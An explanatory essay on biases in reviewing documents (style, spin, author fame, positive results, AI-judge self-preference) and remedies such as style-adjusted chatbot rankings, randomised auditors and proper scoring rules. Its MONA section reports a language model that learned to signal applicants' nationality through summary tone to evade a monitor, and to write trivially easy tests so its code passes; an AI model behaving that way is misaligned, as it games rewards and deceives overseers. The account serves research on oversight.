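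Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022) quotes the figures from an earlier draft of the study. Economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The writing had improved by 0.5 to 0.67 standard deviations on measures such as concision and ease of reading, so the perceived quality of the research rose by roughly a third as much as the quality of the writing.

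Some of that increase may have been fair, because a reader who can't find a paper's main point can't give credit for it. Lines and Ross work for Write Limited, a writing consultancy, so they had an interest in the result, although the design gave them little chance to influence the economists. Even so, six hours of editing is little work if it raises the chance of acceptance by eight points, and a language model can now do something similar in a minute.

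Language editing is supposed to leave a paper's message unchanged. *Spin* changes it by making a null result look favourable, for example by moving attention from the main outcome to a minor one that went well. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment by Boutron and colleagues with 300 clinicians, all of them trial authors, investigators or reviewers. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read a version with spin, and the other half read one without it.

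The clinicians who read the abstract with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.030), but the trial as *less* rigorous, by 0.59 points (p = 0.034). Perhaps some of them sensed that the result was oversold and marked the trial down for it, yet still came away with a better opinion of the treatment. If so, removing spin might protect reviewers even if warning them about it does not.

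Readers without medical training seem to be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron tested patients and carers with news stories about drug studies. Spin raised perceived benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points in the three trials, more than twice the effect on clinicians. The clinicians read different texts, so expertise may not explain all of the gap. But many people who score reports for councils and companies are closer to the patients than to the clinicians in what they know about trials.

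Polish can also matter more to readers than accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In a 2022 randomised trial, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, padded reviews of papers without adding useful content, and evaluators rated the padded reviews more highly.

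AI scorers don't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of the answers' quality. An office that replaces its human scorers with a language model should therefore test whether style influences the model less than it influenced them.

### Judging the method before the result

A positive result also makes reviewers more lenient. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a report on a well-designed randomised trial, differing only in whether the treatment had worked. Each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals reviewed one version.

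| | Treatment worked | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of errors detected | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The methods were the same in both versions, so the difference in the methods scores must come from the result. The last row is more worrying because reviewers found half as many errors when they liked the result, which suggests that their preference affects how hard they look as well as how they score. Adjusting the scores afterwards could correct the 0.71-point difference, but it would not recover the errors they missed.

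Withholding the result might help reviewers resist persuasive but unsound papers. In a *registered report*, the researchers submit their question, method and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers then check in a second round whether they did.

Registered reports contain far fewer successes than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. They may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe, and ordinary review seems likely to encourage authors to hide or rework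 their failures. The comparison doesn't show how many flaws reviewers catch in a study plan, because nobody planted known flaws in the plans.

In the tutor project, the council could have asked for a plan before the pilot began. Reviewers would have read that parents would choose which children used the tutor, and there would still have been time to assign children by lot instead. They also would not have been distracted by the encouraging gap of 9 points against 4, because there were no results yet. If the plan had listed the comprehension test, its absence from the final report would have been obvious.

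Many documents reach the reviewer only after the work is finished. The office can still hide the results and show the method first, but the drafter already knows the results and can describe a method that suits them. An AI drafter could write a convincing plan after the fact in seconds, so the office needs a dated plan that it received before the work began. Hiding the results also suits some documents badly. In a literature review, for instance, the findings of earlier studies are most of what the reviewer has to judge.

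### Taking the names off

Reviewers are kinder to famous authors. Huber and colleagues (2022) invited researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. All the reviewers read the same paper, but some saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the colleague's, and some saw neither. They recommended rejection 23% of the time when they saw the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw the colleague's.

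Hiding authors' names would make review fairer by removing the advantage of a good reputation, but it probably doesn't make reviewers better at finding flaws. Godlee and colleagues planted errors in a paper and found that reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities caught no more of its weaknesses than those who did. This makes sense if reputation mostly affects how much weight reviewers give a flaw, or how many doubts they forgive.

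Deleting the names also deletes some useful information. A drafter with a history of invented references deserves more checking, and a reviewer might reasonably want to know that a drug company paid for a trial. But reviewers may not use such facts much. When the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly showed some of its 838 reviewers the authors' declared conflicts of interest, this made no detectable difference to their ratings. The office can keep names and track records and use them to decide which documents to audit, without showing them to the scorer.

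### Subtracting style from the score

The best-known adjustment for style comes from rankings of chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators separated the effect of style from the rest of the vote. They started with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts each contest from the difference between the two strengths. They then added style to the prediction:

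P(A beats B) = σ(*Q* + β*S*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *Q* is the difference in quality between A and B, *S* is the difference in style, and β is the weight that voters give to style. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A computer finds the qualities and the β that best fit all the votes. This is possible because the length of a chatbot's answers relative to its opponents' varies from vote to vote.

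LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers by dividing it by their combined length, then converted the result to standard units. By this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost the same length, while answers of 20 and 40 are very different. The coefficient (β) for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard unit longer on this measure than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031.

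Suppose that chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, with answers of 600 tokens against 200. The difference divided by the sum is 0.5. If one standard unit is 0.25, *S* is 2, and length contributes 0.249 × 2, or about 0.50. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a total of 0.41, because σ(0.41) is about 0.60. Subtracting gives

*Q* = 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09.

If the model is right, A would win about 48% of the time with answers of equal length, so its lead came entirely from length.

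The adjustment also changed real rankings. In August 2024 it lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applied a similar model to votes on a newer set of chatbots. A chatbot won 20% of contests when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Voters could also declare a tie. The table shows how the ranks of five models changed. The last column also adjusts for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer.

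| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Length matters more than formatting in both rankings, but voters also like other aspects of style. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) later added tone and emoji to its model. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. In April 2025, Arena had said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Adjusting only for length and headings would have missed some of the style that appealed to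 voters.

A more serious difficulty is that an answer may be longer because it is better. It might work through the reasoning or include a caveat that the shorter one leaves out. The model has no way to separate these cases from padding, so it reduces the credit given to both. LMSYS acknowledge this limit, which applies to any adjustment based on votes that people happened to cast. The coefficients also depend on what else is in the model. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

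Because these coefficients vary with the task, a review office would have to estimate its own β from many scored documents. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found them fairly stable over time for ordinary chat. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so in August 2025 the ranking for those answers went back to unadjusted votes by default. Even with its own β, the office would not know which flaws the style had hidden. Adjustment is useful for comparing drafting systems over thousands of documents, but it is of little help in deciding whether to fund one reading tutor.

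In July 2026, Arena added another option that checks facts directly instead of treating style as a stand-in for error. AI search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true, and the ranking combines these estimates with the votes. After more than two million claims, the correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy was positive but weak, so a reviewer who goes by what pleases readers learns little about whether the claims are true. Most of the top models by popularity lost points as accuracy gained weight in the ranking. That would happen with almost any second measure that is only weakly related to popularity, so it doesn't show that popular models are less truthful than others.

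### Does good writing still mean anything?

One objection to hiding style is that it deprives the reviewer of a clue, since a drafter who understands the subject can usually explain it clearly. The objection holds only if people with nothing sound to say find it harder to write well, which was probably true for a long time.

Suppose again that 20 reports in 100 are unsound, and that 80% of the sound reports read well, compared with 40% of the unsound ones. Of the 72 reports that read well, 8 are unsound (11%). Of the 28 that read badly, 12 are unsound (43%). The prose is a useful clue, and an office that hid it would lose information. Now suppose that AI drafting makes 95% of both groups read well. Of the 95 reports that read well, 19 are unsound. That is 20%, the same share as among all the reports, so the office would lose no information by hiding the prose.

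Kusumegi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) studied papers from three large preprint servers. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, more complex language was associated with a better chance of later publication. The relationship reversed among papers that appeared to have had AI help. The researchers concluded that the complexity of a paper's language was becoming an unreliable sign of its merit.

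The finding needs caution because software that guesses whether an AI system helped with a text makes mistakes, and publication is itself the verdict of reviewers who may respond to style. The finding is also about complex writing, and the editors in the economics experiment did nearly the opposite by making papers shorter and easier to read. But complex and clear writing both used to take skill or time, so if complexity is no longer a good sign of quality, clarity probably won't be one for long. Hiding style may also keep reviewers from marking down sound work by people who write in a second language.

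### What a rewriter can break

Style and content are hard to separate, so a rewriter meant to change only the style may also change the content. It can drop a caveat, as can a program that splits a document into claims. It can also repair a flaw, which is worse in a way, because the reviewer then approves an argument that the drafter never made. Here are three ways a plain rewrite of the tutor report could go wrong.

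| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Pupils at six primary schools used the tutor for one term." | "Pupils at six primary schools used the tutor." | The reader no longer learns how short the pilot was. |
| "the national evaluation of 2022 found that they produce lasting gains" | "A national evaluation suggests the gains may last." | A false statement has become a vague one. |
| "which shows that the tutor makes children keener on school" | "The tutor may also have improved attendance." | An invalid inference has become a reasonable guess. |

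To check for such changes, the office can have one person or AI system list the claims in the original and another, who hasn't seen that list, list the claims in the rewrite. Each entry records the claim, any numbers, who or what it applies to, how certain it sounds and which other claims it is meant to support. Someone then compares the two lists and marks every claim that the rewrite has dropped, added, strengthened or weakened. The office sends any differences back to the rewriter, with an instruction to restore the original meaning even where the original is wrong.

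The column for certainty matters because rewriters will tend to remove differences in how sure the drafter was of each claim. The column for support matters too, since a plain list of claims tends to lose the inferences between them. If the original is too muddled for anyone to tell what supports what, the rewriter should keep the muddle and flag it, because putting the sentences in a sensible order might supply an argument that the drafter didn't have.

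The office can also measure the damage by running documents with known flaws through the rewriter and counting the flaws that remain. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of the flaws in the original documents and 35% of those that remain in the rewritten ones. If the rewriter removes or blurs a fifth of the flaws, reviewers catch only 28% of the original number (0.8 × 35%), and the office would do better to leave the prose alone. These rates are guesses, because nobody seems to have published such a count for a modern language model.

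Spin is a special case because it can be evidence about the drafter. Cancer researchers reported in January 2026 that language models can detect likely spin by comparing the impression given by a trial's conclusion with that given by its full abstract. A rewriter that quietly corrected the conclusion would remove this evidence. The office should keep the original, let the reviewer open it after scoring the plain version, and record any change in the score.

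The office could also randomly assign half of its reviewers to read the original and the other half to read the checked rewrite. If the rewrite preserves the claims, the difference between the two groups' average scores measures how much the drafters' style affects scores in that office. This comparison avoids the confusion between length and quality that affects the chatbot votes.

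## Keeping the drafter away from the scoring

Hiding a report's style does little good if the drafter chose the person who scores it. People who want to keep drafters away from the scoring argue that a score is informative only if the drafter can't influence it. They trust how a review is set up more than the reviewer's skill.

Keeping the drafter away from the scoring is attractive because it works without anyone having to spot a flaw. A drafter who can't influence the scoring gains nothing by trying, and might as well spend the effort on the work.

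The tutor project's office could have had a lot of influence over the scoring. It might have seen the council's marking sheet and earlier reports' marks. The council might have let it nominate or even pay the reviewer. The office wrote the two pages that the reviewer reads, possibly with the same AI model that the council uses to give every report a first score.

### Seeing the marking sheet

*Teacher Incentives* (2010) describes a programme in Kenya that rewarded teachers for exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards, but not on other exams. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, while their attendance and the homework they set did not change.

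A drafter who has the council's marking sheet can prepare for it in the same way. If the sheet gives ten points for a comparison group, the drafter will include one. The tutor report had a comparison group, but it compared volunteers with everyone else.

Past marks can reveal an unpublished marking sheet. Suppose an AI drafter submits two versions of a report that differ only in the length of the literature review, and the longer one scores six points more. The drafter's operator now has evidence that longer literature reviews score higher, and can easily test headings, tables and tone the same way. An office can make this harder by refusing near-duplicates and returning written reasons without a score. A later section covers drafters who learn from repeated scoring.

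### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the factory chooses and pays. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common type, should have cost the auditor roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

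Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
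- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were still under the old system. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

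| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings were legal 29 percentage points more often than back-check readings. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. It also removed nearly 70% of the average understatement, raising reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

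Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the reformed factories were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they argue that those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

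The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Factories at more than ten times the limit were warned of closure or had their power cut in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for those less than 1.5 times over. An honest report seems to have changed a factory's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the extra auditing and the equipment that factories installed to pollute less. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

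We can't tell which part of the reform produced the results, because every reformed factory got the whole package and there were too few factories to test each part alone. Some parts might also be useless without the others. Factories that still chose their auditors could pick lenient ones even if the pay were higher, and random assignment at the old price would not cover the cost of measuring anything. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later, and reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the researchers did not randomise that timing, so another change between the two years may have contributed. An office that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on the 80%.

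The back-checks also worked because a second team could take readings from the same chimney. Reviewers' judgments of a report vary more than instrument readings do, so an office that pays reviewers for matching a second opinion may get reviewers who guess what that opinion will be. The conflict of interest, however, should be similar. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, and a company that commissions a review of its own AI-drafted safety case is in the same position as the factories.

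### Writing the file that the reviewer reads

An independent reviewer still depends on the drafter if the drafter prepares the evidence. A former Indian environment minister made this complaint about the country's system for assessing new projects: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

An AI drafter can slant such a file without misstating a figure. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

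With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 received a favourable summary citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary was unfavourable, citing "very little disposable income" from the same figures. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so the monitor had nothing to penalise, and a reviewer who checked the figures against the application would have found them correct.

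The council could avoid this by having someone else summarise the tutor project from its records. The project office could point out factual errors in the summary, but not rewrite it. The council should also choose which records it wants, as an auditor would.

### Rewarding a step before its results are in

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to train AI systems so that they have no incentive to prepare the ground for a later score. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total reward from that step onwards,

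*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

sometimes with less weight on later rewards. A slanted loan summary therefore earns credit when the decision based on it scores well. Their method is called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It rewards the action at step *t* only with

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and *a*ₜ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. What the action goes on to earn has no effect on its reward. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance.

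One of the paper's test environments has a model write the tests for its own work:

1. The model reads a programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles. It writes ten tests, each with an input and the right answer.
2. A fixed language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the possible cases.
3. The model writes a program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes.

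The model can cheat by choosing ten isosceles triangles. All ten tests are valid and correct, but a one-line program that always answers "true" will pass them.

The reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. A program written for varied tests might pass 80% of them, while one written for easy tests might pass them all.

| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
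| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests, but MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer can't tell that easy tests are a problem.

The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests, where MONA's programs did better. With the loans, MONA scored lower than the ordinarily trained model but about as well as is possible without using nationality. In both cases, most of the extra reward from ordinary training was reward that the model should not have earned.

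A system trained with MONA also won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The coding experiment was also artificial, since the prompts told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

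MONA's main limit for document review is that it only removes the incentive for tricks that take more than one step, and writing a persuasive but unsound report can take just one. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the system still gains by making the overseer think well of what it has just written. MONA might stop an AI drafter from learning to slant an evidence file to win a later score, but it would not stop the drafter from learning to write a report that flatters its reader.

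The overseer's approval also has to be a real forecast. In one experiment, researchers instead based it on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary, and the model being trained went back to signalling nationality through tone. An office may therefore lose this protection if it rewards an AI drafter for how things turn out, as some supporters of scoring by outcomes would like.

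### When the same model drafts and scores

AI evaluators seem to favor AI-written text, especially their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models.

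How much a judge seems to favour itself depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models judge answers to medical questions, including their own, and found that every judge favoured itself to some extent. One GPT model, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors, although it inflated its own scores the least. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, yet ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competitors because its answers were much weaker. An office that looked only at how often a judge ranks its own answers above others would miss the Qwen model's bias.

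A model might also prefer its own text because the text is better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" judgement of each answer from the score the judge gives its own answer. Other work, such as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), uses questions with checkable answers to examine cases where a judge wrongly prefers its own answer.

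Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may be close to guessing when it judges the answers, and a guess will favour its own answer about half the time. They had each judge compare the better answer with its own worse one, and then with a similarly bad answer by another model. They counted as self-preference only the difference in how often the judge picked the worse answer. When they applied this correction to earlier experiments, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

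In their tests of the Qwen 2.5 family of models on open-ended questions, a panel of three other AI models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
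| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model judged no better than chance, which makes it look like the most biased judge in the first column of results. The largest chose its own worse answer much less often, but about half of that rate depended on the answer being its own. This fits the résumé finding that larger models favour themselves more. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the trend may not continue.

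Other work suggests that self-preference depends on the judge recognising, or believing, that a text is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had picked each set. When the sets were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used ordinary outputs and a fixed list of criteria. On coding tasks, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means no preference, was 1.88 when a judge recognised the output as its own.

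The bias is probably real but smaller than the first studies suggested. The dispute matters less for a review office than it might seem, because the office's scores would still include the mistakes that a judge would make about anyone's work, which Roytburg and colleagues rightly subtract to measure favouritism. A model that misses a flaw while drafting may well miss it again while scoring, even if it has no preference for its own text.

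The obvious remedy is to remove any label that names the drafting model and score with another developer's model. A different model from the same developer may be too similar to the drafter. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats favouring one's own model family as a separate bias, because a judge can favour text from a related model even if it never sees its own. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a false appeal to authority, and found that a second model from the same family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy.

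Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee independent scores either. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges from different families given the same prompt still make related mistakes. More votes add little when mistakes are related. Going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The office still needs some human scores to compare with the AI ones.

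### How much to keep secret

Hiding the scoring criteria from drafters, which separation seems to require, is unfair to honest ones, who may lose points for leaving out something that nobody asked for. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled a worker who has two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. In their model, uncertainty about which task will earn more discourages the worker from doing only the easy one, but also exposes the worker to more risk. Honest drafters face that risk too, and a small charity is less able to bear it than a consultancy that submits fifty reports a year.

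Hidden criteria are also hard to contest. If the council rejects the tutor report under a rule that the project office has never seen, the office can't argue that the reviewer misapplied it, and the council can't easily prove that it had the rule beforehand. Hidden criteria also leak through returned marks or through former reviewers who become consultants. A leaked marking sheet is worse than a published one because only insiders can prepare for it.

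Even as a defence against cheating, secrecy works only under some conditions. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares deciding whether to reveal what a test covers with deciding whether to tell drivers where the police are. If there are few police, announcing their positions at least stops speeding on those roads. Hiding them works better when police are plentiful or fines are high, because drivers will then obey the limit everywhere.

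The same reasoning applies to a report with 20 sections, of which the office can check five. Suppose a check always exposes a faked section, and the drafter gains 1 from each fake that gets through. If the office keeps its choice of sections secret, each section has a 25% chance of being checked. If the penalty for each exposed fake is 4, faking a section is worth 1 − 0.25 × (1 + 4) = −0.25 on average, so the drafter does every section honestly. If the penalty is only 1, faking a section is worth 0.5 on average, so the drafter fakes all 20.

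| Penalty | Honest sections if the choice is secret | Honest sections if the office announces it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

An office with weak penalties would do better to announce what it will check, and to choose the five sections that matter most.

An office with stronger penalties can publish its principles and keep the specific test items secret. The Gujarat reform did roughly this. Auditors knew the chance of a back-check was 20% and how the bonus formula worked, but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The council could likewise announce that it will ask for every outcome the project measured and compare the main claims with their sources, without saying which claims it will check or which school's records it will open. The project office could then prepare only by having complete records and accurate claims at all six schools.

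Undisclosed items become less useful over time because drafters tell one another about them. The office can replace the items each round and publish the old ones with the marks they earned, which also gives a rejected drafter something to appeal against. But publishing them helps the next drafter guess what future items will look like, so the office needs a large and varied supply.

Rotating reviewers limits what a drafter can gain by studying one reviewer's tastes. But Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, and the old audits were still mostly unreliable, presumably because the factory also chose the replacement. So the office needs to assign the reviewers as well as rotate them. Rotation also has a drawback in complicated work, where each new reviewer has to learn the background. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who need time to learn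 a client's books, might stay for longer than a year. Human reviewers also differ in how harshly they mark, so an office that rotates them should have some reports scored by two reviewers to see how much a drafter's mark depends on who scored it.

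## Scoring documents and reviewers by later outcomes

Supporters of scoring by outcomes would wait for a project's results and mark both the drafter and the reviewer against them, because persuasion affects a document's reader but not whether its predictions come true. For example, a persuasive report can win the tutor project its money without making the children read any faster.

The drafter first has to state checkable predictions, with a date for each. The tutor report contains only a recommendation, so the council would send it back and ask for a prediction such as "If 20 more schools assign children to the tutor by lot in September, those children will read at least 3 points faster than the others in July, and will still be ahead a year later." The reviewer then records a probability for each prediction, and the council makes its decision as usual, without waiting for the results. When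 the results arrive, they determine part of the drafter's fee and the reviewer's pay or reputation. If an AI system drafted the report, its developer can use the results as a training reward.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The usual way to mark a probability is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two reviewers both approve the tutor, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6, and the prediction fails. The confident reviewer scores 0.81 and the cautious one 0.36. A record of approvals alone would count them as equally wrong. If the prediction had come true, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16.

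A reviewer does best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. If they believe the probability is *p* and report *f*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Michael and colleagues gave the judges in their debates a logarithmic score based on another proper scoring rule.

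Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a reviewer who believes 60% can expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1, so the rule encourages exaggeration. A prize for the best reviewer has the same effect, even when the office uses Brier scores. If ten reviewers all believe that a project has a 60% chance of success, and nine report 0.6 while the tenth reports 1, the tenth has a 60% chance of winning outright. An office should therefore base reviewers' pay on their scores, not their rank.

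### Do good grant scores lead to good research?

Review offices rarely compare their scores with later outcomes, but researchers have done so for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score proposals for the NIH, which converts each score to a percentile, with 0 the best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched about 137,000 grants to the papers and patents they produced. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, experience and institution. A percentile score ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren welcomed the result as a sign that reviewers "on average have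 a clue".

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

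The two analyses disagree less than it seems. Li and Agha measured whether better-scored grants do better on average, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score separates one grant from another. In the reanalysis, a score ten points worse was associated with about 96 fewer citations, but the standard deviation between grants was about 600. A difference of 96 matters to an agency that funds thousands of projects but gives very little help to a panel choosing between two. Removing the worst-scored grants also makes prediction harder, but this probably isn't the main reason the results differ, because Li and Agha found the strongest relationship among the best scores.

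Neither analysis measured how well reviewers catch unsound proposals. Citations measure influence, and a persuasive paper with a wrong conclusion can be cited often. Li and Agha found that, after their adjustments, better scores were associated with more highly cited papers but not with fewer papers in the least-cited fifth. Screening out failures matters more to an office worried about unsound documents, but the panels seem to be worse at that than at spotting successes.

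### Betting on which studies will replicate

A closer measure of soundness is whether a finding *replicates*, that is, whether researchers who repeat the study get a similar result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast the replication of 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters could read the original paper and the replication plan. They first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the traders gave the finding a 70% chance of replicating.

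If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting replication, the final market prices were right for 73% of the findings and the average survey answers for 66%. Both were too optimistic. The average price implied a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets were right for 86% of a set of findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 61% of those in economics, where assuming that every finding would replicate would have been just as accurate.

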